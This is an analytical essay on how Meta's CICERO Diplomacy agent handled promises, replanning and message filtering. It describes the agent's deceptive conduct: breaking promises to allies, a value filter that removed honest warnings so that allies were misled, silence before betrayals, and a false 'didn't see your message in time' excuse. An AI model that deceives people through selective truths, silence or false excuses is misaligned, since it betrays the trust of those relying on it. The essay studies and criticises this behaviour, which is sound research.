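CICERO ran 256 rounds of piKL with each opponent separately, using only the conversation it shared with that opponent. Otherwise, its forecast of France's moves might have reflected a secret deal between CICERO and Austria.

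### How CICERO chose its own action

Once CICERO had predicted what the others would do, it used a simpler rule for itself. It played the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003

The first term is CICERO's expected score if it plays a. The second is a penalty for actions that a human player in its place would be unlikely to take after the same conversation. A promise affects this penalty by making the promised action more probable under the anchor policy.

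Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this λ is small, but say that it made CICERO prefer actions consistent with the dialogue when several had similar values. Noam Brown wrote more directly on Reddit, as MetaAI_Official, that CICERO "always tries to maximize its own score", with a penalty for departing from human-like play.

CICERO applied the rule to a shortlist of 35 actions because there were far too many to consider them all. It drew 30 candidates from the anchor policy and another 30 from a network that had no access to the conversation, including any promises made in it, then kept the 35 that the anchor policy rated most likely. A promise did not rule out any action, though an extremely surprising betrayal might not make the shortlist.

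### The price of a promise

The following illustration uses invented probabilities. CICERO is playing Austria and has promised to support Italy into Bulgaria. It is choosing between two actions. One gives the support, and the anchor policy makes it 90% likely. The other withholds the support and sends an army from Trieste into Venice, and the anchor policy makes it 2% likely. The difference between their penalties is

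0.003 × (ln 0.90 − ln 0.02) = 0.003 × ln 45 ≈ 0.011

CICERO keeps the promise unless taking Venice would raise its expected score by more than 0.011. That threshold is about 8% of the average score, which is 0.143.

A single supply center can be worth much more than that. If a game ends with six players holding 8, 7, 6, 5, 5 and 3 centers, a player with five centers scores 0.120. Taking one more from the player with seven would raise that score to 0.175. A betrayal that made this extra center 21 percentage points more likely would gain enough to make up for what it lost.

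The price also grows very slowly as the promise becomes firmer, because the rule uses the logarithm of the probabilities.

| Chance of keeping the promise | Chance of breaking it | Price of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 0.002 |
| 90% | 2% | 0.011 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.018 |
| 90% | 0.02% | 0.025 |
| 90% | 0.0001% | 0.041 |

Making the betrayal a tenth as likely adds only 0.007. The promise would be worth an average player's whole score only if keeping it were nearly 500 billion billion times as likely as breaking it.

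Even these figures may be too high. An action is a full set of orders, so there are usually several actions that keep a promise about one army but give the others different orders. If the 90% is split evenly among three such actions, each has a probability of 30%, and the penalty for breaking the promise falls from 0.011 to 0.008.

The rule can also work against a promise, because it penalizes unlikely actions whether or not they break an agreement. If most people in Austria's position would say the same friendly things and then attack, the anchor policy may give the attack a probability of 50% and the promised support 30%. CICERO would then attack even if both actions had the same expected value.

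The first turn may have been an exception. Meta multiplied the values of λ by ten for that turn so that CICERO would expect and play a more human range of openings. If this included the λ for CICERO's own choice of move, as that aim suggests, the penalty in the example would have been 0.11 on that turn, almost an average player's whole score.

### CICERO expected more loyalty than it gave

CICERO predicted other players' moves using six values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.3, which it adjusted for how volatile the position was. Its own value, 0.003, was near the bottom of that range. Before the adjustment, a player with the highest value would need to gain 1.14 to break the promise in the example, which is more than the whole score, so no possible gain would be enough.

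Bakhtin and colleagues did this because they wanted the conversation to strongly influence what CICERO expected from others, while leaving CICERO "more leeway to deviate" when the most human-like action was a poor one.

In the same calculations, CICERO's own λ also came from the wide range, because opponents would not know what kind of player they faced. The Italy in CICERO's forecast was therefore dealing with an Austria that might be very loyal. This was a reasonable model of anonymous games, but it meant that CICERO planned for opponents who trusted it more than its rule for choosing moves justified.

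That trust could make a betrayal more attractive. When CICERO promises Italy support in the Balkans, the forecast for Italy also changes, and may make Italy more likely to send its armies east and leave Venice empty. The promise therefore raises both the penalty for attacking Venice and the expected gain. The logarithm keeps the increase in the penalty small, but nothing similar limits the gain.

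### A new plan after every message

CICERO recalculated its moves after every message and played the last set it calculated, so an agreement made two minutes earlier could influence those moves only as part of the conversation used in the calculation.

Bakhtin and colleagues show why an agent needs to replan. In their example, CICERO plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. It offers to call the fight off, so that England can deal with Russia and France with Italy. They then give England three different replies:

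- *England agrees* to leave the English Channel if CICERO's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will do so, withdraws its fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
- *England refuses*, saying it can't trust CICERO. CICERO now expects an attack with about 90% probability, keeps its armies on the coast and sends its fleet against Edinburgh.
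- *England asks for more*, and wants CICERO to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland as well. CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps armies at the coast, because leaving both places would make it too vulnerable.

An agent that stuck to its peaceful plan after the second reply would lose territory, and nobody would call it dishonest for dropping an offer that England had turned down. But CICERO replanned in the same way after a firm agreement, and in response to messages from any player. The board doesn't change while the players negotiate, so a message from Turkey alone can lead CICERO to abandon a promise to Italy.

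Even a message with no useful information could have this effect. After CICERO had sent its first message of the turn, each update could add ten newly sampled actions to the list it considered, and one of them might be a profitable betrayal. CICERO also estimated its expected score from a sample of 1,000 combinations of the other players' actions, so a new sample could reverse the ranking of two almost equally good plans.

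On average, though, talking made CICERO cooperate more. Brown and colleagues compared the orders it gave in the league with those it would have given before any conversation that turn. They counted supports between CICERO and another player for moves that the other side actually made. CICERO's final orders produced 2.6 of these per game, while its initial plans would have produced 2.1. The human players in the same games averaged 3.5. Much of the effect of talking probably came from better forecasts of what others would do. If Italy is very likely to attack Bulgaria, supporting the attack may be Austria's best move whether or not Austria has promised to.

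Frequent replanning also makes it hard to prove that CICERO was insincere. *We need to talk about Cicero* points out that someone could defend even its recorded betrayals by assuming it formed a new, honest plan before each message. The essay calls this hair-splitting. The defense is weak, but the planner could work that way.

### What a lost friendship cost

Human players often keep promises because they will need the same ally next year. Meta's announcement describes a player who gives up a short-term gain to keep an ally who may help on the next turn. CICERO could take the ally's future help into account only if its value function reflected it, and Meta had trained that function without any dialogue.

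The value function learned from games that CICERO's planning system played against itself. The players in these games only submitted orders, because simulating conversations in all of them would have taken an enormous amount of computation. To keep their play realistic, Meta anchored it to a model of how all seven human players tend to move together. That model had learned from games in which people talked, so it captured some results of negotiation, such as two neighbours joining forces against a third. The value function also took recent orders as input, so it could learn that attacking a neighbour tends to lead to a damaging war.

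If the boards and the orders were the same, CICERO calculated the same expected value for attacking a player it had just promised to help as for attacking one to whom it had promised nothing. The calculation left out any extra anger over the broken promise and any help that the victim would now refuse to give.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO considered dialogue only in terms of actions on the current turn, and did not model how its messages might affect relationships over a whole game. In its announcement, however, Meta claimed that CICERO could work out that it would need a particular player later in the game and plan how to win that player's favor. The dialogue model could write messages that sounded like this, but the planner could not calculate what the favor would be worth.

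Emily Dinan wrote on Reddit that memory limits typically restricted CICERO's models to a few turns of dialogue. A promise made in 1902 about 1905 would probably be missing from their input by then, so it would no longer affect even the anchor policy.

A planner that tracked relationships would have a reason to keep small promises, but it could also build trust in order to exploit it in one very profitable betrayal, so it would not necessarily be more honest. Bakhtin and colleagues say only that such a model might let CICERO use dialogue "more strategically".

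### No duty to tell the ally

No rule required CICERO to tell an ally that it had changed its plan, and the component that controlled when it sent messages could not detect that a warning was needed.

The message scheduler was a model that Meta trained to predict when human players send their next message. It received the conversation and the state of the game, but not CICERO's intents. Brown and colleagues note that CICERO could therefore stay silent when its plans gave it a reason to write. They added two rules to make CICERO more talkative. In the first two years of the game, it tried to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, it tried to write to a player if its initial intent for the turn involved supporting or convoying one of that player's units, receiving such help from them, or attacking a common enemy.

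The second rule prompted CICERO to start conversations about cooperation, but used only the plan from the beginning of the turn. If CICERO agreed to support Italy and then decided to attack instead, neither rule prompted it to write again. Italy might still get a message if the scheduler predicted that a human would send one, but the dialogue model would have to base it on a hostile intent.

### Several conversations at once

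CICERO's conversations could also become inconsistent with each other, because separate machines generated the messages to each opponent and updated the orders. Meta chose this setup because new messages often arrived before CICERO could finish a reply. If each one had made it start again, it might never have sent a reply.

For example, CICERO might start writing a promise to support England while it plans to do so. Ten seconds later, Germany offers a better deal, and the machine that handles the orders switches to an attack on England. The machine writing the message carries on, so the promise goes out after the plan has changed.

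In this case, the promise was already false when England received it, rather than becoming false through a later change of plan. The delay usually lasted only seconds, but because of it, CICERO's design did not fully guarantee even that the system was sincere about its current plans, as Mike Lewis had claimed it was.

### The case against binding promises

Meta had a good reason to let the planner override the conversation. A player could write to CICERO, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" An agent that always followed the conversation might then leave Paris, even though it had never agreed to.

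A low λ protects against this trick. After Russia's false thanks in the earlier example, the imitation model gave Belgium 85%. Even if Norway had all of the remaining 15%, with λ at 0.003 CICERO's rule would favor Belgium by only 0.003 × ln(85/15), or about 0.005. England would still go to Norway if that was better by more than this margin. With λ at 0.3, the rule would favor Belgium by 0.52, more than half the total score, and the trick would nearly always work.

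Simulated games also show the danger of relying on imitation. When Brown and colleagues put one agent that imitated human players against six copies of CICERO, the imitator scored 4.5%, less than a third of an equal share. Gullibility was probably only part of the reason, since the imitator was also worse at planning in general.

Brown and colleagues tested versions of CICERO without intents, without dialogue and with a weaker value function. They report no test of how a higher λ for CICERO's own moves would have affected its score or its promises, so none of this shows that λ had to be as low as 0.003.

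A higher λ would have been a crude solution anyway, because it would have made CICERO more likely to honor falsely claimed agreements as well as real ones. The argument about Paris is a reason to ignore promises CICERO never made, but a much weaker reason to break a promise CICERO proposed itself after its planner had calculated that the deal was good. To treat the two differently, Meta could have recorded the orders CICERO promised in its own messages and added a separate penalty for breaking them, much as later methods penalize broken agreements. Meta already had a model that could turn a message into the orders it implied, but used it only to label training data.

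A penalty for breaking promises would need exceptions. If Italy writes that it has decided to leave Bulgaria alone, Austria's promised support is useless and Italy no longer expects it. CICERO, playing Austria, would have to recognize that this message released it from the promise, and also notice when a player was only pretending that an agreement had changed.

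## Filtering out nonsense and contradictions

The dialogue model often wrote bad messages even when its input included CICERO's real plan. CICERO sent an average of 128 messages per game. At the error rates in the expert ratings, about 16 of them would have misstated the board position and about nine would have contradicted the plan. Brown and colleagues worried that a nonsensical message could make CICERO lose an ally. It could also lead to more nonsense, because a language model tends to imitate its own earlier messages.

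Meta therefore ran the dialogue model's candidate messages through a series of filters, and CICERO could send only those that passed. Sixteen classifiers flagged nonsense, the intent-correspondence filter removed messages that contradicted the plan, and some simple rules removed repetition and discussion of subjects CICERO had no information about. A separate value filter removed messages likely to lower CICERO's score.

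### Making bad messages on purpose

A classifier needs examples of both good and bad messages. Meta used human messages as the good examples. For the bad ones, it corrupted human messages or had weak language models write poor ones. This produced millions of examples without anyone having to label them.

The simplest method was to swap names, so that "Move to Paris this turn" became "Move to Picardy this turn". The new sentence reads just as well, and only someone who knows the board and the conversation can tell that it's wrong. Meta also left some messages intact but deleted one to three messages that came before them, so that they no longer followed from the conversation.

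Half of the classifiers learned from examples made with a more flexible method. Meta blanked out short runs of words until half of a message was gone, then had a language model fill the gaps. This model had no access to the board or the conversation, so the words it filled in were plausible but often wrong. If Austria had written "My army in Serbia will support you into Bulgaria", the refilled message might offer support from Budapest into Rumania instead.

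Meta adapted this method to two known weaknesses of the dialogue model. To catch counting errors, it trained a version of the refilling model on messages containing numbers from 2 to 18. It trained another version on messages with words like "can't" and "won't", because a wrong negation can turn a refusal into a promise. To produce bad explanations, Meta had a weak model complete openings such as "I moved to the English Channel because..."

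| How Meta made the bad examples | Classifiers | Messages each one blocked in live games |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names of powers or places | 3 | 0.8% to 5.5% |
| Removed earlier messages | 1 | 1.2% |
| Refilled blanked-out words | 8 | 9.5% to 19.7% |
| Refilled messages containing numbers | 1 | 4.8% |
| Refilled messages containing negations | 1 | 7.6% |
| Had a weak model write the whole message | 1 | 18.1% |
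| Had a weak model complete an explanation | 1 | 18.8% |

Twelve of the classifiers also received CICERO's intent. A damaged message often didn't match the original message's intent, so these classifiers could learn to flag both mistakes about the board and orders that weren't in the plan.

### One vote was enough

Each of the 16 classifiers estimated the probability that a message was nonsense, and CICERO discarded the message if any estimate was above that classifier's threshold. Using all 16 catches more mistakes than any single classifier could, but a false alarm from any one of them is enough to discard a good message. In live games, no classifier blocked more than 20% of messages, but together they blocked 52.78%.

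Meta chose the thresholds by trying random combinations on messages from games that CICERO had played against humans during development. Experts had labelled 1,448 of these messages, 348 of them as nonsense. At the final thresholds, the classifiers flagged 63.19% of all the messages. They caught 314 of the 348 nonsensical ones, a recall of 90.2%, but also blocked 601 of the 1,100 sensible ones. Nonsense made up 24% of the messages before filtering and about 6% of those that remained.

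Losing more than half of the good messages was less serious because the dialogue model could write replacements. At this flag rate, it had to write an average of 2.72 messages to get one past the classifiers. The main drawback was the time this took, since each turn lasted only five minutes.

A subtler risk was that the classifiers would favor empty messages, since a precise plan for six units has many more chances to contain a mistake than a message like "ok". Brown and colleagues found that the classifiers reduced the median length of messages by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. Bakhtin and colleagues also counted references to places, units and other game terms, and concluded that the filtering did little harm to the variety of messages. These measures are rough, because a long message full of place names may still not commit CICERO to anything.

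On a separate evaluation set of 362 messages, the classifiers caught about 80 of the 96 nonsense messages (83%). This is a better guide to their performance than the 90.2% measured on the messages used to set the thresholds, although Brown and colleagues describe using both sets for tuning and evaluation. Because the sample included only 96 nonsense messages, the true rate could be from about 75% to 90%.

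By a rough estimate, 5% of the messages that passed the classifiers were still nonsense, or six or seven per game before the other filters removed any. This assumes that the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense while blocking 53% of all messages, and that 15% of CICERO's messages were nonsense before filtering. Experts found that 15% rate in messages from ten league games played before the final version of CICERO joined.

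Better classifiers would have been hard to build. In *AutoReply* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), a study by several members of the CICERO team, experienced players labelled messages from related Diplomacy chatbots that were playing each other. About 12% were nonsense, and many of those looked reasonable. In one, Russia told Italy it should have taken Marseilles when it had the chance, but Italy already held Marseilles. A classifier trained directly on the labelled messages caught 73% of the nonsense, but only 25% of the messages it flagged were nonsense.

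Shi and colleagues also tried a method similar to the lie score, which had used likely complaints to find dishonest turns. They used the dialogue model to estimate how likely the recipient was to answer with something like "I don't understand your message". An automatic search found 2,805 replies that tended to follow nonsense. Using all of them, the method caught 51% of the nonsense, and 29% of the messages it flagged were nonsense. The most useful single reply was, unexpectedly, "that is an excellent idea actually".

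Larger language models can have the same problem with false alarms. When Wongkamjan and colleagues used Llama 3 in 2025 to find messages that contradicted CICERO's expected strategy, it marked almost half of the data as deceptive.

Nobody has shown that the nonsense classifiers helped CICERO win. Against six bots that imitated human players, its score rose from 32.0% to 35.8% when Brown and colleagues turned the classifiers off. But CICERO also scored higher against these bots when it sent more messages, whatever the content.

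### Comparing a message with the plan

A message can make perfect sense and still contradict what CICERO is about to do. The intent-correspondence filter was meant to catch these messages. It used a model that predicts a player's moves from the board and the conversation, and compared two predictions:

Δ = P(a | x, y) − P(a | x)

Here a is the action CICERO plans to play this turn, x is the board and the conversation so far, and y is the candidate message. The first probability assumes CICERO has sent the message, and the second assumes it hasn't. If sending the message lowered the probability by more than 0.005 (half a percentage point), CICERO discarded it.

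Suppose CICERO is playing Austria and plans to support Italy into Bulgaria, and the model gives that action a probability of 40% before the message (the probabilities here are invented). The candidate "I need Serbia to hold this turn" lowers the probability to 10%, so the filter blocks the message. The candidate "Serbia will support you" raises it to 70% and passes. A question about Turkey might leave the probability at 40%, so it would pass too.

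An advantage of this test over checking whether a message names the right orders is that it could block some messages that were misleading without being literally false. For example, if Austria plans to attack Venice, "You have nothing to fear from me" mentions no order, but it makes an attack look less likely.

However, the filter was weakest when the plan was surprising. If it compared plain probabilities, as Brown and colleagues describe, an action with a probability below 0.005 could never fall by more than 0.005. Suppose the model gives Austria's attack on Venice a probability of 0.004, and a reassuring message cuts this to 0.0001. The attack is now 40 times less likely according to the model, but the drop is only 0.0039, so the message passes. Since an action is a full set of orders, its probability can be low even when one part of it is fairly predictable. A threshold based on the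 ratio of the two probabilities would have avoided this problem, though it might have blocked more harmless messages.

### How many contradictions it caught

Meta calibrated the filter on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of the agent had played against humans. Annotators found that 20 of them contradicted the intent. With the threshold at 0.005, the filter caught 65% of the contradictions and blocked 24% of the other messages.

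| | Contradictions | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 20 | 993 |
| Blocked | 13 | about 238 |
| Passed | 7 | about 755 |

The share of contradictions fell from about 2.0% to 0.9%. The filter also removed about 18 other messages for each contradiction it caught. If the same rates held in the league, CICERO would still have sent about one message per game that contradicted its current plan, or fewer if the nonsense classifiers caught some of them.

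The starting rate of 2% is lower than the 7% in the expert ratings, probably in part because the experts deliberately picked interesting situations. The two sets of messages also came from different versions of the agent. If contradictions were more common when the stakes were high, the average of one per game could understate the problem.

The recall figure is also uncertain. Meta used the same 20 contradictions to set the filter's threshold and to measure its recall, which tends to make a filter look better than it is. Even without that problem, catching 13 out of 20 is consistent with a true recall from about 43% to 82%.

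The two published accounts also differ slightly. Bakhtin and colleagues call the 1,013 messages a test set and write that the filter removed "24% of all messages", while the supplement gives 24% as the share of other messages lost. Either way, contradictions made up about 0.9% of the messages left after filtering. In live games, the filter blocked 18.78% of the messages the dialogue model generated.

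A Diplomacy expert also reviewed the filter's decisions in five games that the agent played against itself. Most of the blocked messages were not clear contradictions, but the expert called them either bad dialogue or "generic waffle" and thought the conversation was better without them. The expert found no contradiction that would have helped the agent if the filter had let it through. This somewhat supports Andrew Goff's view that honesty put CICERO at little disadvantage, although the agent was talking only to copies of itself.

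### Nobody checked the plan against earlier promises

The intent-correspondence filter checked each new message only against CICERO's current plan, so a message could pass even if that plan conflicted with what CICERO had already told other players.

Suppose CICERO, playing Austria, promises to support Italy into Bulgaria. The message passes the filter because it matches CICERO's plan at the time. If the planner then switches to an attack on Venice, the filter checks each new message against the new plan, so it can stop CICERO from repeating the promise to Italy. But it can't withdraw the first message or make CICERO warn Italy. If CICERO sends Italy no more messages, the filter has nothing to check, and no filter checks CICERO's orders.

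Wongkamjan and colleagues describe a similar case. Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. Germany may not have meant to deceive, but the researchers still count this as deception because England still relies on the agreement and may waste its support on a move Germany never makes. They list consistency between communication and actions among the skills a system needs to master Diplomacy, and conclude that CICERO had not yet mastered communication.

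Meta claimed in its announcement that CICERO's filters ensured its dialogue was consistent with the state of the game and with previous messages. The nonsense classifiers did receive earlier messages, so they could flag a new message that didn't fit the conversation. But this check compares messages only with each other, not with CICERO's plan, and could make honesty harder after the plan changes. Suppose CICERO promises to support a player, then decides to attack Venice instead. A classifier might flag "I'm attacking Venice" as nonsense because it contradicts the promise, while "I'm still supporting you" fits the conversation but contradicts the new plan. A vague message could be consistent with both the conversation and the plan.

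### CICERO contradicts its own request

Meta published an example in which CICERO, playing Austria, contradicts itself. It asks whether Italy can move one army from Venice to Piedmont and another from Apulia to Venice. Italy, played by one of the paper's authors, replies that this is the plan. Later, CICERO writes, "I'm not a fan of the move to Venice," and asks whether Italy plans to hold there. "You suggested I move to Venice!" Italy answers, but agrees to hold. CICERO replies that all is good in that case.

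The intent-correspondence filter was unlikely to catch this contradiction because it only used CICERO's own planned orders, and both messages were about Italy's orders. CICERO probably contradicted itself because it changed the orders it wanted Italy to submit. It chose these again whenever it made a new intent, so each message could have matched the intent at the time. The nonsense classifiers had a better chance of catching the mistake because they had access to the conversation, but they also let it through.

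Meta presented the exchange as evidence that its filters were imperfect. CICERO broke no promise here, and Italy seems to have been only briefly confused.

Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players in the league didn't recognize CICERO as a machine from mistakes like this because they were short of time and people sometimes make similar mistakes. They suggest that games with longer negotiations would be a harder test.

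### Simple rules and a list of blocked words

Meta added some simple rules for problems that didn't need a classifier. CICERO couldn't repeat a message word for word within a turn. It also couldn't send a player a message of fewer than 20 characters if it was the first that turn or if the previous one was also under 20. Meta added this rule because short, dull messages tended to lead to more of them. Other rules blocked offensive language, web addresses, common names and text that imitated the website's automatic notices.

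Brown and colleagues tested these rules on 1,330 unfiltered messages from CICERO's first 15 league games. The rules blocked 15.5% of them, mostly for being too short (10.0%) or repetitive (3.8%).

One rule targeted ungrounded chat about personal life, earlier games and website problems, which the dialogue model had learned from human players. Meta collected examples from games the agent played against itself and blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". The list caught only 10 of the 1,330 messages in the league sample.

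A word list doesn't check whether a claim is true. It blocks every message that contains "internet" and lets through any false excuse that uses other words, such as CICERO's claim to have been on the phone. One of the chatbots that Shi and colleagues studied wrote, "Sorry, the webpage keeps sending duplicate messages," when it hadn't sent any duplicates. Blocking "webpage" would have stopped that sentence, but not the same excuse about "the site". A filter would have needed a record of the bot's sent messages to check the claim. Claims about a personal life couldn't be checked against any record, because CICERO had no personal life. Meta would have had to block the whole subject, however the model phrased it.

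The nonsense classifiers were unlikely to fill this gap. Meta had trained them to tell human messages from damaged ones, so a human player's remark about a phone call counted as a good example, as did every well-written human lie in the training data.

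## Withholding messages that would hurt CICERO

A sincere message can hurt CICERO if it goes to the player CICERO is about to attack. The dialogue model always received CICERO's real orders, so if CICERO planned to move into Venice, the model might tell Italy. The other filters offered little protection, because a warning about Venice is consistent with the state of the board, and the intent-correspondence filter favored messages that made the planned attack look more likely.

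Bakhtin and colleagues built the value filter to reduce this risk by removing messages likely to lower CICERO's own score.

### Scoring a message by its effect

The dialogue model wrote eight candidate messages, and CICERO estimated what would happen if it sent each one. It added the candidate to the conversation and had the anchor policy make a new forecast. It then ran piKL, the planning algorithm, to predict the recipient's orders after reading the message. Finally, it calculated its own expected value:

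V(m) = Σ π(b | m) × u(a, b), summed over the recipient's possible actions b

Here π(b | m) is the probability that the recipient takes action b after receiving message m, and u(a, b) is CICERO's expected value if it plays its planned action a and the recipient plays b. The planned action is the same for all eight messages, so their scores differ only because of what they lead the recipient to do.

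When the two players want the same thing, this calculation favors clear messages. If CICERO, playing Austria, plans to support Italy into Bulgaria, the best message is one that gets Italy to attack Bulgaria. But if CICERO plans to take Venice, the best message is one that gets Italy to leave Venice unguarded. The formula doesn't take into account whether the recipient ends up believing something true.

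Bakhtin and colleagues explain that they let a message affect the score only by changing the predicted orders. A single network trained to predict CICERO's score directly from a message might confuse causes with correlations. For example, it might treat cheerful messages as a cause of winning, when players may write more cheerfully because they are already winning. The piKL step also limited the credit for wishful requests, because it predicts that Italy, for example, will probably refuse to give up Rome for nothing.

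Second, the recipient's predicted orders did not adapt to CICERO's chosen action, because a real opponent would not know it. This is a sensible way to model simultaneous moves. It also means that a surprise attack kept its full value as long as the message didn't reveal it.

### When the filter removed messages

CICERO applied the filter only when the choice of message seemed to matter. The highest of the eight values had to exceed the lowest by at least 0.007, roughly 5% of an average player's score, or by at least 10%. The 10% condition made a difference only when CICERO was doing badly and the lowest value was below 0.07, because 10% of any higher value is more than 0.007.

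If the eight candidates met either condition, CICERO discarded the three with the lowest values and picked at random from the other five. Meta set the thresholds so that this would happen about 15% of the time. At that rate, the filter would have affected about 19 of the 128 messages CICERO sent in an average game.

In its announcement, Meta AI described the filtering as a way to "maximize value", which overstates what this filter did. The team chose not to have CICERO always send the top-scoring message, because it wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

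To test the filter, Diplomacy experts compared messages it had kept with messages it had removed, in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time and the removed one 38% of the time. The true rate for kept messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 70%, or in a wider range if the experts had no preference in some situations. The filter therefore seems to have improved the messages somewhat. The experts judged which message was better for playing Diplomacy, so the test did not measure how many attacks CICERO gave away or how many players it misled.

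### Eight true messages and one false impression

An invented example shows how the filter could mislead someone without selecting a lie. CICERO, playing Austria, plans to support Italy's attack on Bulgaria, as agreed, and to move its own army from Trieste into Venice on the same turn. Italy's army in Rome can move to Venice, which would block CICERO's army, or head east. CICERO's expected value is 0.20 if Italy leaves Venice open and 0.15 if it doesn't.

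| Candidate message to Italy | Chance that Italy leaves Venice open | CICERO's expected value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serbia will support you into Bulgaria." | 80% | 0.190 | Kept |
| "With my support, you should get Bulgaria." | 78% | 0.189 | Kept |
| "Are you still moving Greece to Bulgaria?" | 74% | 0.187 | Kept |
| "What do you think Russia will do next?" | 70% | 0.185 | Kept |
| "Good luck against Turkey this turn!" | 68% | 0.184 | Kept |
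| "I can't promise anything about Venice." | 40% | 0.170 | Removed |
| "I'll help in Bulgaria, but Trieste is moving too." | 30% | 0.165 | Removed |
| "Sorry, I'm taking Venice this turn." | 4% | 0.152 | Removed |

The values differ by 0.038, so the filter applies. All eight messages are consistent with Austria's orders, and the three the filter removes are the only ones that hint at the attack. If CICERO had picked from all eight at random, Italy would have left Venice open about 56% of the time. With the filter, Italy leaves it open 74% of the time.

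If CICERO sends the first message, it is sincere and keeps its promise, but Italy is still misled and loses Venice. The filter makes this more likely by removing the messages that would have corrected Italy's mistake.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe the intent-correspondence filter and the value filter as parts of one approach. The first selects messages that strengthen the other player's belief that CICERO will do what it plans, and the second selects messages that lead the other player to act in CICERO's favor. These aims are compatible between allies but conflict before an attack. If CICERO plans to attack Venice, a promise to leave it alone may fail the first filter and a warning may fail the second, so the messages most likely to pass both are about something else.

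### What could still leak

The value filter could not reliably keep an attack secret. If five of the eight candidate messages revealed the move to Venice, the filter would remove three of them, and two of the five messages left would still reveal it. CICERO would then have a 40% chance of sending one of those two. If all eight revealed the attack equally clearly, their values would be almost the same, so the filter would not apply.

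This happened because the filter compared the candidates only with each other. It did not calculate the expected value of sending nothing, which may be the best choice for a player about to attack.

The score also did not account for leaks through third parties. According to the supplement, CICERO predicted how a message would change the recipient's orders, but not how the recipient might pass it on. If CICERO told Germany about an attack on Russia, the score would not include the risk that Germany would warn Russia. The *Science* paper describes the calculation more broadly, as covering all players' policies, but even that would not include a future message from Germany to Russia.

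### Silence before a betrayal

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player and co-author of the *Science* paper, later described how CICERO behaved when an honest answer would have hurt it. His account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., August 2026), a collection of 26 stories of surprising behavior by AI systems.

Zijlstra says CICERO generally did not lie about what it was doing. But when CICERO planned to betray a player or do something else the player would clearly dislike, it "just wouldn't message that player once it had decided on its plan". It sometimes did the same after an ally rejected its proposal and suggested something worse for CICERO.

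He attributes this to the value filter. In his account, the dialogue model produced candidate messages that were honest about the hostile plan, and the filter rejected them all because none was strategically useful, so CICERO had nothing to send.

This does not match the published rule, which always keeps five of eight messages. Zijlstra may have been describing an earlier version of the agent, or using "the filter" to mean the whole series of checks. A filter that compared sending each message with sending nothing could have rejected all eight, but neither the paper nor its supplement describes one.

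CICERO could also fall silent if its filters rejected every candidate message. The nonsense classifiers blocked about 53% of messages in live games, and the intent-correspondence filter blocked about 19%. If the two checks were independent, together they would reject about 62% of candidates, and all eight candidates in a batch about 2% of the time. Rejections were probably more common before an attack, since a friendly message could contradict the plan and an honest one could contradict the earlier conversation. If each candidate had a 90% chance of rejection, all eight would fail about 43% of the time. CICERO might still have tried again with new candidates, but negotiation lasted only five minutes.

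The message scheduler, which imitated human timing, could also leave a player without a reply. CICERO had to reply unless the scheduler gave at least a 75% probability that no further message would follow. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this threshold on 59 incoming messages that annotators had marked as needing a reply or not, and it was right for 92% of them. They also wrote that ignoring a message can be an advantage, for example when the other player "suggests an undesirable plan". That resembles Zijlstra's case of the ally with a worse proposal.

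The scheduler had no access to CICERO's intents, but if human players tend to go quiet before they attack, it could have learned to go quiet in similar positions. After the first two years of a game, Meta's extra rules for starting conversations did not prompt CICERO to message a player it planned only to attack.

Zijlstra's description of the silences is valuable because he saw the agent's internal workings during development. But he doesn't say how many there were, and his explanation for them is harder to accept as it stands. The published design supports the more modest conclusion that the value filter made CICERO less likely to send honest warnings, and that several other parts of the system could leave it silent when it had too few acceptable messages.

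### "I didn't see your message in time"

CICERO's messages after a silence are harder to defend. Zijlstra recalls that it "quite often" opened the next round of negotiation with an apology along the lines of "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", adding that it would otherwise have changed its orders. He noticed this particularly when CICERO was still working with the player but had just made a move the player disliked.

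He presumes that CICERO learned the excuse from its training data, because people often say this after they have not replied for a while. This fits the way Meta trained the dialogue model, which had learned which words tend to follow a silence. A human player who apologized this way may have been telling the truth, since people do miss messages in a five-minute turn.

CICERO, however, recalculated its plan whenever a message arrived, so unless the message came in the last few seconds, the planner had already taken it into account and chosen the unwelcome move anyway. In that case, both parts of the excuse were false, because CICERO had received the message and the message had not changed its orders.

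The other filters were no better suited to catching this excuse than to catching CICERO's other false ones, because an apology for the last turn seldom conflicts with the planned action and reads like an ordinary human message. The value filter may even have made CICERO more likely to send it, because if human players tend to keep cooperating after an apology, the anchor policy would predict that and the message would score well.

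According to Zijlstra, the excuse worked surprisingly well as long as CICERO did not use it repeatedly with the same player. The other player often accepted the move as an understandable mistake and kept cooperating, while CICERO kept what it had gained. Andrew Goff, posting as MetaAI_Official, defended CICERO by saying that it meant its messages and only later changed its plan. That defense does not cover the excuse, which was not a statement about a plan and was false when CICERO sent it, even if CICERO did not intend to lie.

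According to Zijlstra's explanation, the silence came from a filter that Meta wrote and the excuse from imitating people. Dharna and colleagues instead present both as strategies that a system trained by reinforcement learning had discovered. That description fits CICERO poorly, because its value function learned by reinforcement learning in games without dialogue, where it could not have discovered that an apology works. The combination of silence and excuse was still effective, even though no part of CICERO had planned it.

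### Discretion or deception

Meta defends the value filter by arguing that negotiators do not have to reveal everything. After their comparison with Rock-Paper-Scissors, Bakhtin and colleagues write that effective communication "exercises discretion about the information revealed". The players in the league had chosen a game in which everyone keeps some plans private. Silence also differs from a lie in practice, because a player who gets no answer can become suspicious and guard Venice, while a false promise gives that player a reason not to.

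The comparison with Rock-Paper-Scissors works best for open enemies, because allies in Diplomacy rely on each other's help, unlike opponents in Rock-Paper-Scissors. It also applies better to silence than to the messages in the Venice example, where CICERO leaves out the attack but keeps talking about cooperation, so Italy has no missing reply to make it suspicious.

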